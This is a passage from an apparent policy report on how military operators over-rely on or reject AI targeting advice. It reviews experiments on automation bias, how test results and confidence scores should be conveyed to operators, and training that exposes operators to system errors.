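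When respondents received advice, they changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the rate depended on their background in AI, an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20 per cent of the time, those with somewhat more 25 per cent, and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

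Skill at the task also mattered. Respondents who got every practice round wrong later switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI adviser as extensively tested had a smaller effect, raising the switching rate by just under two percentage points. People who distrusted AI in general paid less attention to this description than those who already viewed AI favourably, which is a problem for a military that hopes to reassure sceptical operators with test results.

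The main weakness is that Horowitz and Kahn's headline measure counts every switch. Someone who uses the advice well, changing a wrong answer to a right one, raises the rate as much as someone who does the opposite. So the peak at 25 per cent shows that people with a little AI background were the most willing to change their answers, but not necessarily that they were the most biased.

An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring bias. It counts the switches between right and wrong answers and calculates the share that went from wrong to right. Among respondents who had done badly during practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent for those with little AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is better evidence that knowing about AI helps, but it leaves out everyone who refused right advice, so a respondent who switched once in ten rounds and happened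 to be right would get a perfect score.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets and offered a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

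The aircraft differed in the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tails. In the harder rounds, one of these features was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by eye. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the easier rounds, and only when the adviser was an AI.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | What the percentage is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission errors | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | Easier rounds with AI advice |
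| Commission errors, predicted by regression | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Algorithm aversion | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | Easier rounds with AI advice |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% | Practice rounds |

The cadets made fewer than half as many commission errors as the civilians. The percentages in the first two rows differ mostly because they have different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right and a commission error was impossible. The regression uses only the rounds where the AI was wrong, about half of the total, so its percentages are about twice as high. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and AI background.

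Even the regression's figures are lower than the over-reliance rate defined earlier, because they include rounds where the respondent's first answer was already wrong and a switch from right to wrong was impossible. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, the over-reliance rate was about 11 per cent for the cadets and 35 per cent for the civilians. These numbers are only approximate, since the scored rounds had a time limit and were probably harder than the practice rounds, but the gap between the groups probably doesn't shrink when over-reliance is measured properly.

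The civilians scored 52 per cent in practice, when random guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50. Many of them were presumably guessing, or not trying very hard. A person who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their own answer to the advice of a well-tested system. The civilians' apparent weaker resistance to automation bias may therefore be partly due to weaker knowledge of the aircraft.

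The result for algorithm aversion is less reliable than the one for commission errors. Kahn and colleagues define aversion as rejecting correct advice, and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups and equally common in each (44.4 and 45.1 per cent). But about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, would have had correct advice, and the paper counts 229 of those as aversion. If a cadet kept a wrong answer in all 229, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. They got 77 per cent right in practice. The count therefore seems to include many cadets who were right from the start, received advice that matched their answer and kept it. If so, the similar rates in the two groups are very weak evidence about who rejects good advice.

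### How cadets responded to news about testing

For communication between testers and operators, the most important finding from Kahn and colleagues is that cadets switched at a rate of 0.085 when told the adviser had been extensively tested and 0.046 when told it was still being tested. Civilians switched at nearly the same rate under both descriptions (0.117 and 0.114).

These rates also use a different denominator from others in the paper. The paper gives overall switching rates of 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for civilians, but the cadets' rates in the two conditions, 0.085 and 0.046, can't average 0.14. They add up to roughly that figure, so the paper seems to have divided the switches in each condition by the rounds in both. The cadets' true rates were probably about 0.17 and 0.09. The ratio between them is unchanged, and it is still the clearest sign in the experiment that a single sentence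 about testing can change how future officers use advice.

Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets have learned "justified confidence", meaning that their expectations of a system match its real accuracy. The experiment can't quite show that, because the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. The cadets responded to a label that would normally be informative, but here the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one. In the field, trusting the label would help them if it reflected good tests under relevant conditions, but would mislead them if a supplier applied it to a system that nobody had tested at dusk.

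### Whether training explains the difference

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, makes appropriate use more likely, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Participants were not randomly assigned to West Point or a civilian university. The academy selects its students, who may have been more careful to begin with. The cadets were all at one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries. More of the cadets were men (72 per cent against 43), and more had a technical education (59 per cent against 36).

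The civilians were surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots were widely used and many people had seen an AI make a confident mistake. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task did not change and that the average person's understanding of AI probably hadn't changed much either. The first point is right, but the second is an assumption they could have tested by surveying a new group of civilians in 2025.

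Their regression also gives some reason to doubt that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. If it did, respondents with more AI background should have made fewer commission errors, but neither background nor practice score had a significant effect. This isn't decisive, because the regression includes rounds where the first answer was already wrong. Skilled respondents are less likely to give up a right answer, but they also start with more right answers, so the two effects may cancel out.

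Even if training does explain the result, it may not hold for serving officers. The cadets had not spent months with a system that was nearly always right, the situation in which earlier research found more automation bias. The experiment also did not measure omission errors, such as a cadet failing to notice a launcher that the software had missed, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to change their answer.

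A stronger test would randomly assign serving personnel to different training and then measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. To measure omission errors, it would also need rounds in which a target is present but the machine gives no alert.

### Other experiments on decisions to use force

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July, used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Explanations of the AI's advice reduced this aversion.

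According to a reader's comment under the Schneier post, the experiments compared advice from an AI with advice from human analysts. A preference for the human advice shows how people feel about its source, but we would also need to know which recommendations were right to tell whether that preference made their decisions worse. If an AI recommends a strike that would kill many civilians and an officer hesitates, the hesitation may be good judgement.

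The finding and the accounts of Israeli officers approving Lavender's targets in seconds could both be true, although they seem to conflict. Personnel who know researchers are watching may take more care than an officer with a long list of targets and standing approval to adopt the list.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, sometimes with AI labels on the screen and sometimes without. They found no significant effect of the labels in either direction. They limit this conclusion to fairly simple scenes, where people felt confident about what they could see for themselves. The design measures the labels' overall effect, so help with some choices and harm to others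 could cancel out.

People who are less sure of what they saw may be much easier to sway. UC Merced's *Study* describes a simulated drone-strike experiment in which participants' first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time. After a robot gave them unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50 per cent of the time. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims and urged them to treat the simulation as real. Interviews afterwards indicated that they had taken it seriously, so indifference is not a good explanation for the drop.

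These experiments suggest that tests using clear scenes don't reliably predict how operators will behave when the picture is blurred and the stakes are high. Because the experiments used different tasks, people and measures, their results don't show that Israeli personnel are more averse to AI than Australians or Americans.

### What surveys of trust can and cannot show

Some studies of military personnel measure trust in AI without giving participants advice to accept or refuse. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, many of whom had decades of service. They read about an imaginary war in which the US Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in it on a five-point scale. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenario, including how precise and autonomous the AI was, who regulated it, and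 how many civilians died. This design, called a conjoint experiment, allows researchers to estimate the effect of each feature separately.

Average trust, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.70 when the AI had the highest precision and 0.59 when it had moderate precision. Officers preferred systems that shared control with a human (0.68) to fully autonomous ones (0.59). Civilian deaths mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of deaths. International or US regulation raised trust, but adoption of the technology by rivals such as China made no clear difference. The answers were fairly stable, with ratings agreeing 87 per cent of the time when officers saw the same scenario twice.

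These results show that officers hold discriminating opinions about AI. Lushenko argues that the results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically, but the survey did not test how officers respond to a machine's advice. None of them received a recommendation, so none could make a commission error. An officer can sincerely say that precision matters and still accept a wrong label at the end of a long shift. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

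Researchers who have measured both attitudes and behaviour have found a moderate link between them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but their stated reliance accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so. A higher rate of following advice also does not show that people follow it when it is right.

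The West Point data show a similar gap. The cadets scored slightly higher than the civilians on the index of trust in AI (0.61 against 0.59) but made fewer than half as many commission errors. The groups did differ on one item in the index, with civilians on balance agreeing that AI is more accurate than humans and cadets disagreeing. In the regression, however, the index as a whole did not predict who would follow wrong advice.

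Raees and Papangelis give two reasons why trust in a system doesn't always match reliance on it. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, which doesn't show what they will do when it disagrees. Others, such as an analyst with three minutes to vet a target, may distrust a system but have to rely on it.

Trust surveys are more useful for learning what officers want to know about a system than for measuring over-reliance. One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted to see precision above 95 per cent before trusting an AI to carry out strikes with no human to hold accountable. A test team could report a system's precision and the conditions in which it holds.

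## Test results and training given to commanders and operators before use

Precision, which the officer in Lushenko's survey wanted to be above 95 per cent, is the share of a system's alerts that are correct. Testers usually report it together with recall, the share of real targets that the system finds. A detector can do well on one and badly on the other. If it flags one of 20 launchers and nothing else, its precision is 100 per cent and its recall is 5 per cent.

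Both figures depend on the pictures the testers used. An operator who hears a figure without the test conditions can't tell whether it applies to the pictures on the screen, and an impressive figure may then encourage over-reliance.

### What testers measure, and where

Accuracy is only the start of a useful test. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, want developers to break it down by type of object, and to compare results on the training data with results on data from the place where people will use the system. They also ask whether

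- the errors follow a pattern
- the same input always produces the same output
- a small change in the input can change the output a lot
- the system reports how confident it is in each output
- performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions that the designers planned for.

Operators also need some of these answers. If a small change can flip the output, they need to know when a case is close to the threshold. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green when a quantity is above 50 per cent and red otherwise. The Israeli software also had a sharp threshold, showing a green light when civilian presence was 25 per cent or less, so buildings at 25 and 26 per cent would have looked completely different to a commander.

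Testers also have to tell users which conditions they did not test. The software may not be able to warn users itself because, as Larwood and colleagues point out, it is hard to detect when a system has reached the edge of its planned conditions. Some of the untested conditions may be the most important ones. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues that the fragility of current models is most dangerous in the situations where a military most needs autonomy, such as when an enemy has cut communications.

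Software that performs well in controlled tests can fail in real use. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by the US National Academies, describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists in controlled tests but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. The researchers discovered the causes only when they went to the clinics. For a targeting system, the equivalent would be a test with the unit's own cameras, network and analysts. Testing the software alone can show how many buses it flags as launchers, but measuring how many of those labels a tired analyst will pass on requires including analysts in the test.

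Predictions about people are much harder to test than object labels. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes them from predictions based on physical laws. Testers can check software that predicts where a missile will land by firing missiles repeatedly, but they can't rerun a war to see how often an enemy commander retreats, and there is little combat data to learn from. A commander who receives both kinds of prediction from the same platform should know that the physical predictions have a measured error rate and the predictions about people may not.

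### A detector that is 90 per cent accurate

Suppose testers show a launcher detector 1,000 objects, half of them launchers. It catches 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other objects, such as buses and lorries. The unit that receives the detector watches a region where only 2 per cent of objects are launchers.

| Per 1,000 objects | In the test (50% launchers) | In the region (2% launchers) |
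|---|---|---|
| Launchers flagged | 450 | 18 |
| Other objects flagged | 50 | 98 |
| Launchers missed | 50 | 2 |
| Other objects correctly left unflagged | 450 | 882 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of alerts that are right | 90% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged objects that are launchers | 10% | 0.2% |

The detector performs as well in the region as it did in the test, with the same overall accuracy of 90 per cent. But about five in six of its alerts are now wrong, because there are so many more buses to mistake for launchers. Overall accuracy is a particularly poor guide when targets are rare, since even a detector that never flagged anything would be 98 per cent accurate in this region.

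If *r* is the share of launchers that the detector catches, *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, and *p* the share of all objects that are launchers, then:

precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The testers can supply *r* and *f*, but the unit's intelligence staff have to estimate *p*, and their estimate will be rough. If the true share of launchers is 1 per cent, only 8 per cent of alerts will be right, and if it is 5 per cent, 32 per cent will be. Even this range is far more useful to an analyst than "90 per cent accurate". The calculation also assumes that *r* and *f* are the same in the region as in the test, which may not be true if the region's buses look different.

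The table's last row also implies that, in the region, analysts with limited time should spend most of it on the alerts, because only about one unflagged object in 440 there is a launcher. In the test, an alert and a lack of alert were equally likely to be wrong, so both deserved checking.

A commander who requires 90 per cent certainty before acting could accept the detector's alerts under the test conditions, but not in the region, where their precision is far lower. To restore 90 per cent precision there, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. The unit could instead require further evidence. If a second source has the same error rates as the detector and its errors are independent, 62 per cent of the alerts it confirms will be right. A third such source would raise this to 94 per cent, but only about 15 of the 20 launchers would trigger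 alerts from all three.

Judging by these numbers, a lot could have depended on the Israeli military's decision to require one piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two. The numbers also rely heavily on the assumption that the sources' errors are independent. An analyst who looks at the same blurred picture as the detector tends to make the same mistakes, so the analyst's agreement adds much less than a report from someone who has seen the vehicle.

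Ignoring the base rate can lead to under-reliance too. *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, observes that false alarms commonly cause people to neglect automation, often because nobody considered how rare the condition was when setting the alarm. Analysts who have heard that the detector is 90 per cent accurate may at first report too many buses as launchers. After a week of false alarms, they may start to dismiss alerts without looking and miss the 18 real launchers.

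### How "90 per cent" becomes "tested"

The number of cases behind a result also matters. If the testers showed the detector 20 launchers at dusk and it found 18, the detection rate would again be 90 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 68 and 99 per cent.

A careful tester would put all this in a report. The programme office might then shorten the report to "90 per cent accurate" for a briefing, and a trainer might tell operators that the system has been tested extensively. Nobody has lied, but the operators do not learn the false-alarm rate, the mix of objects or the warning about dusk. Hearing that the system was tested can still change what they do, as it did with the West Point cadets.

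A short summary can keep what the operator needs if someone writes it for the operator's setting. For this region, it might read, "About one in six alerts is likely to be a real launcher. The system was tested in desert by day, barely tested at dusk, and not tested in towns." To write it, the trainer needs the full report and the intelligence staff's estimate.

Commanders could also watch some of the testing. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. A commander who has watched the detector flag a row of buses depends less on how someone else words the briefing.

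### Accuracy figures from real systems

Few accuracy figures for real targeting systems are public, and the best known are now old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven made correct identifications about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. At those rates, analysts who accepted Maven's labels would have made more mistakes than analysts working without it, though they would have worked faster.

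The 60 per cent figure is an average and could mislead. If a quarter of the pictures came from bad conditions and Maven got 30 per cent of those right, it must have got 70 per cent of the rest right. Analysts would then have had reason to trust Maven more than the average would justify when their pictures were clear, and much less when they were poor.

In the second case, a system overstated its confidence. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting model was right only about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. An operator who saw 100 labels at that confidence would expect about ten to be wrong, but about 75 would be. A commander who required 90 per cent confidence would have approved them all. Testers therefore have to check the confidence scores as well as the labels, by collecting all the outputs with a score of about 90 per cent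 and counting how many were right. Operators are better off not seeing scores that fail this check.

These figures are too old to serve as estimates for the software that US forces use today, because developers have had years to improve their models. Comparable figures for Maven in 2026 do not appear to be public. Operators may see classified test results, but outsiders can't check whether they do or in what form.

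### Letting operators experience the system's errors

Operators may not check a system even after reading that it can fail, so psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried letting people experience failures during training. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each reading to see it, which let the researchers record who checked what.

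In the first of these experiments, some of the 24 participants encountered false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports that those who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, they checked no more than the others when the aid reported no fault, so they would have been no better prepared for a fault the aid missed.

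Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure on 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following instructions. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid worked perfectly for half the students and missed two of the ten faults for the other half. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

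At the first missed alarm, 80 per cent of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced missed alarms in training. The training thus greatly reduced omission errors. By the second missed alarm, the difference had almost disappeared (22 against 18 per cent), because the students who had only been warned had learned from the first. In a targeting cell, operators without the training might miss a launcher before they learn the same lesson.

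The training made no difference to commission errors. About 74 per cent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. Learning that the alarm could fail did not make them doubt the diagnoses. For the launcher detector, this suggests that trainees need to see both missed launchers and mislabelled buses, because practice with one may not prepare them for the other.

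A larger experiment did find fewer commission errors. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students work with a similar aid. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. All 88 then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Two of the 44 students who had already experienced a wrong diagnosis followed the final one (4.5 per cent), compared with nine of the other 44 (20.4 per cent).

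After the early failure, the students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they went on checking. They opened 97 per cent of the relevant readings, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no failure. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect on commission errors. This is encouraging, but 20 correct diagnoses over two hours are a poor proxy for several months of working with a reliable system.

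Of the 11 students who made commission errors, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen, and one followed the aid despite knowing that the readings contradicted it. A military that required analysts to open the source data before approving a target could therefore confirm from the logs that they had opened it, but not that they had taken it in. It would learn more by sometimes asking them what the data showed.

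These results come from small groups of students at one laboratory, working on an unfamiliar task for a few hours. The experiments focused on missed faults and the acceptance of wrong diagnoses, so it is unclear whether the training also made people reject more correct ones. Checking also takes effort. In one experiment, students who had experienced missed alarms clicked on about a third more readings per minute while the aid reported no fault. An analyst with three minutes per target may not have time for a similar increase in checking.

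### What general courses on AI can do

Teaching people about AI in general takes fewer resources than exposing them to the failures of a particular system, but the evidence that it works is mixed. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulation study in which participants who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Crews were as prone to the bias as single decision-makers, so a second analyst is not a reliable substitute for training.

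A more recent trial gives less reason for optimism. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In 2025 they diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, while those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 28 points.

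The trial shows that a 20-hour course does not make people immune to wrong advice. It can't show whether the course helped, because every doctor had taken it and there was no untrained group for comparison. Over-reliance may not explain the whole gap between the groups, since the control group received good advice and may have done better partly because of it.

No published trial appears to have exposed serving military operators to a targeting system's errors and measured what they did afterwards. The nearest military evidence is the West Point comparison, in which the researchers did not assign the training. The case for training that includes system errors is therefore reasonable, but the evidence comes mostly from other fields.

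Trainers also have to choose which errors to show, and how many. If half the labels in a course are wrong and only one in 20 is wrong in the field, operators may learn to reject good advice. The order matters too, because people's early interactions with a system strongly shape how they use it later, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So a supplier's demonstration in which everything works would be a bad first lesson. Testers could help by giving trainers the pictures that the detector got wrong, sorted by condition, as well as the error rates.

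### Rules for use, qualification and certification

In the CSET report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) link test results to decisions about who may use a system and when. Their first recommendation is that commanders set the time, place and context in which their forces may use it. They also want forces to be ready to change the software's settings as conditions and the commander's risk tolerance change.

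For the launcher detector, a commander might let analysts forward daytime alerts from open desert after one independent check, require two checks at dusk, and forbid its use in towns until someone has tested it there. Analysts could then act on the test results even when they have no time to think about false-alarm rates. But these rules help only if the commander has sound reasons for them, and a commander under pressure for more targets can relax them.

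The second recommendation is to train operators thoroughly in a system's capabilities and limitations, and to require those involved in lethal operations to pass an exam for their role. CSET's summary does not specify the exam questions. The Berlin experiments suggest that a written test would be too easy, since students who had heard that the aid could fail still followed its wrong diagnosis.

One practical examination is the "reliance drill" proposed by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. It tests whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. An examiner could give an analyst 40 pictures with an AI detector's labels, some of them wrong, and count how many wrong labels the analyst accepts and how many correct ones they reject. The drill is safest in a simulator, because a false label planted in a live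 system might reach someone who can order a strike.

An examination for operators doesn't cover a commander who never uses the software. The IAPS policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* recommends training commanders and technical staff as well as operators. Commanders need to know that the software may report six launchers when there is only one, though they don't need to know how to correct a label.

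Third, CSET wants units to be certified repeatedly instead of once. As part of this cycle, they would share performance figures with data scientists, operations analysts and testing experts, who could check whether the system still works well enough for its use. CSET bases these measures on its analysis of how such systems fail and reports no trial in which certified units made fewer errors. The measures would still give a military a regular chance to notice that its test results no longer apply.

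### When the software keeps changing

Test results can go out of date even if the software doesn't change. The National Academies committee gives the example of a model trained on old images of one region and then used to find targets in another. In 2022, the committee found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking its AI for such drift, or for telling operators how well an AI suited their current problem. It proposed a dedicated workforce to maintain AI, much as mechanics maintain aircraft, whose duties would include reassessing accuracy and coordinating with testers.

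Updates can also make operators' experience misleading, as in the gate example, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. Suppose the old detector gets 900 of 1,000 test pictures right and the new one gets 920. The update might have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 70 and introduced 50. Either would appear in a briefing as a rise in accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent. In the second case, operators would face 50 new errors on the kinds of pictures where experience had taught them to trust the detector.

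Testers can run the old and new versions of the software on the same pictures and list every answer that changed from right to wrong. Operators could then practise on a few of these cases before the new version goes live, which might take an hour instead of a full course. The committee suggests that militaries track software changes for unintended effects on operations and people, and ask users about usability after each update.

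Comparing versions on old images doesn't show how the new one will perform in a new place, and new tests take time. In a region where 2 per cent of objects are launchers, testers have to identify about 1,000 objects to find 20 launchers, which is still too few for a precise detection rate. If updates arrive every two weeks, the results for one version may be ready only after the next has replaced it. Pressure to move fast adds to the problem. ARI notes that the US Secretary of War has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

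A military could sort updates by their effects. A change to the colour of a button might need only a notice, while a retrained model or a new language model would need new tests and a new drill before anyone used it for targeting. Until the drill is over, a unit may do better with the old version, whose errors its operators know, unless the update fixes something more dangerous than the errors it could introduce.

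## What the system tells the operator, and what the operator tells the commander

Test results describe how a system performs on average, or at best in each kind of condition. An analyst who knows that five in six of the launcher detector's alerts are false still has to decide about the one on the screen. The software can help by showing details of that case, such as a confidence score, an explanation, the source and age of the data, or a warning that conditions are unfamiliar. It can also withhold its advice until the analyst has given an answer. The analyst then reports a conclusion to someone who may see none of this information.

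### Confidence scores

A vision model produces a raw number for each possible label, and a standard formula turns these numbers into scores that add up to 100 per cent. The formula does not ensure that these scores, which look like probabilities, match how often the labels are right, as the overconfident Air Force model showed. Developers can adjust the scores so that they match, which makes the model "well calibrated".

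Well-calibrated scores don't always help an analyst choose which alerts to check. In the region where 2 per cent of objects are launchers, 116 of every 1,000 objects trigger an alert, and 18 of those are launchers. A detector that gave every alert a score of 16 per cent would be well calibrated, but its scores would not separate the likelier launchers from the rest. Suppose instead that 20 of the alerts have a score of 70 per cent and include 14 launchers, while the other 96 have a score of 4 per cent and include four. The detector makes the same errors, but the analyst now knows which alerts to check first. A busy analyst would also be tempted to ignore the 96 low-scoring alerts, and so miss four launchers.

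Scores can become wrong when a system moves to a new place. Half the objects in the detector's test were launchers. Even if its scores were perfectly calibrated for that mix, and launchers and buses look the same in the region as in the test, the scores will be far too high because launchers are much rarer there. Correcting a score means converting it to odds and multiplying by the odds of a launcher in the region (2 to 98), since the odds in the test were even. A score of 90 per cent is odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 2/98 gives odds of about 0.184 to 1, which is a probability of 16 per cent.

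| Score on the screen | Actual chance of a launcher in the region |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 16% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

A commander who wants 90 per cent certainty would need a score of about 99.8 per cent. Few analysts could work this out between alerts, but the software could calculate it if the intelligence staff entered an estimate of how common launchers are.

Even accurate scores may not lead to better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people use a model to help predict whether strangers earned more than $50,000 a year. Confidence scores helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it wasn't, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need information the model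 lacks. An analyst who sees a low score on a blurred picture learns that the label may be wrong, but not what the object is. So a low score is most useful when the analyst can check another source, such as radar or a second drone pass.

Chatbots often answer without a confidence score, so users judge their confidence from the wording. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read language models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates became more accurate when the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence. The same change could help users of an intelligence chatbot if its internal confidence is well calibrated for intelligence questions, which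 general knowledge tests can't show.

### Explanations

When a system labels an image, software can estimate which parts of the image most affected the label and highlight them. It can also show similar images from the training data. A language model can explain its answer in prose, but the explanation may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

An explanation should help the analyst find a reason to reject a wrong label. If the coloured area covers the road instead of the vehicle, the detector may have learned that launchers tend to appear on that kind of road, and the analyst should doubt the label. But explanations can also make people more willing to accept whatever the system recommends.

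Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations had improved decisions in earlier studies only when the AI was more accurate than both the people and the human-AI team. This is a weak test of explanations, because if a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its users 70 per cent, anything that makes them agree with it more often will usually raise their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them recognise the model's errors.

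Bansal and colleagues therefore used an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The tasks were to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, and to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. People with AI advice were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong, and did not improve accuracy further.

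This makes it harder to interpret the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which explanations reduced Israeli personnel's aversion to advice from an AI targeting system. The explanations may have helped the personnel recognise good advice, but they may also have made them more willing to accept any advice, as happened with Bansal's participants.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model's explanation contradicted itself, or when the answer came with sources. A contradiction is a warning that users can recognise without knowing the subject. Training a model to write smoother explanations might remove that warning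 without making the answers more accurate.

Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies published since 2015. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making decisions more accurate. Very technical or very simple explanations can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They think it is more promising to get users to engage with the evidence and verify the advice. Much of the work they reviewed comes from medicine and other civilian fields, so how far it applies to a targeting cell is a matter of judgement.

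Users can test the reasoning behind some advice themselves. The National Academies committee recommends letting them run sensitivity analyses, in which they change an input to see whether the output changes, in appropriate settings. For example, a planner could lower the estimate of an aircraft's fuel by 10 per cent and see whether the software still ranks that aircraft first. If it doesn't, the planner knows to confirm the fuel figure before passing on the recommendation. This takes time, so it suits a planner working on tomorrow's missions better than it suits the guard at the gate.

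### Why the cost of checking matters

Some explanations do reduce over-reliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of checking it. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants in total. In most of the experiments, participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

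A maze is a convenient task because researchers can make it harder to solve without making the advice harder to understand. When the maze was easy, participants could check the AI's answer themselves, and an explanation made little difference. When it was hard, an explanation that showed the route made checking much easier, and participants accepted fewer wrong answers. Explanations that were hard to follow helped less. Participants also over-relied less when they could earn more money for a correct answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations had not made checking easier.

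We can write this trade-off as a simple rule. Checking is worthwhile when

*C* < (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of the check, *p* is the chance that the advice is right, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal an error, and *L* is the loss from acting on wrong advice. Suppose a label has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, a check catches 80 per cent of errors, and a wrong label wastes an hour of the unit's time. The check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average. A one-minute check is worth doing, and a five-minute check is not.

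If the wrong label could lead to a strike on a bus, the loss is far greater than an hour and the five-minute check is clearly worthwhile. But the analyst who has to spend those five minutes bears little of the loss, which falls on the passengers. An analyst whose commander counts targets per shift may skip checks that the commander would want if asked. Better explanations lower *C*, but only orders and incentives can make the analyst feel more of *L*.

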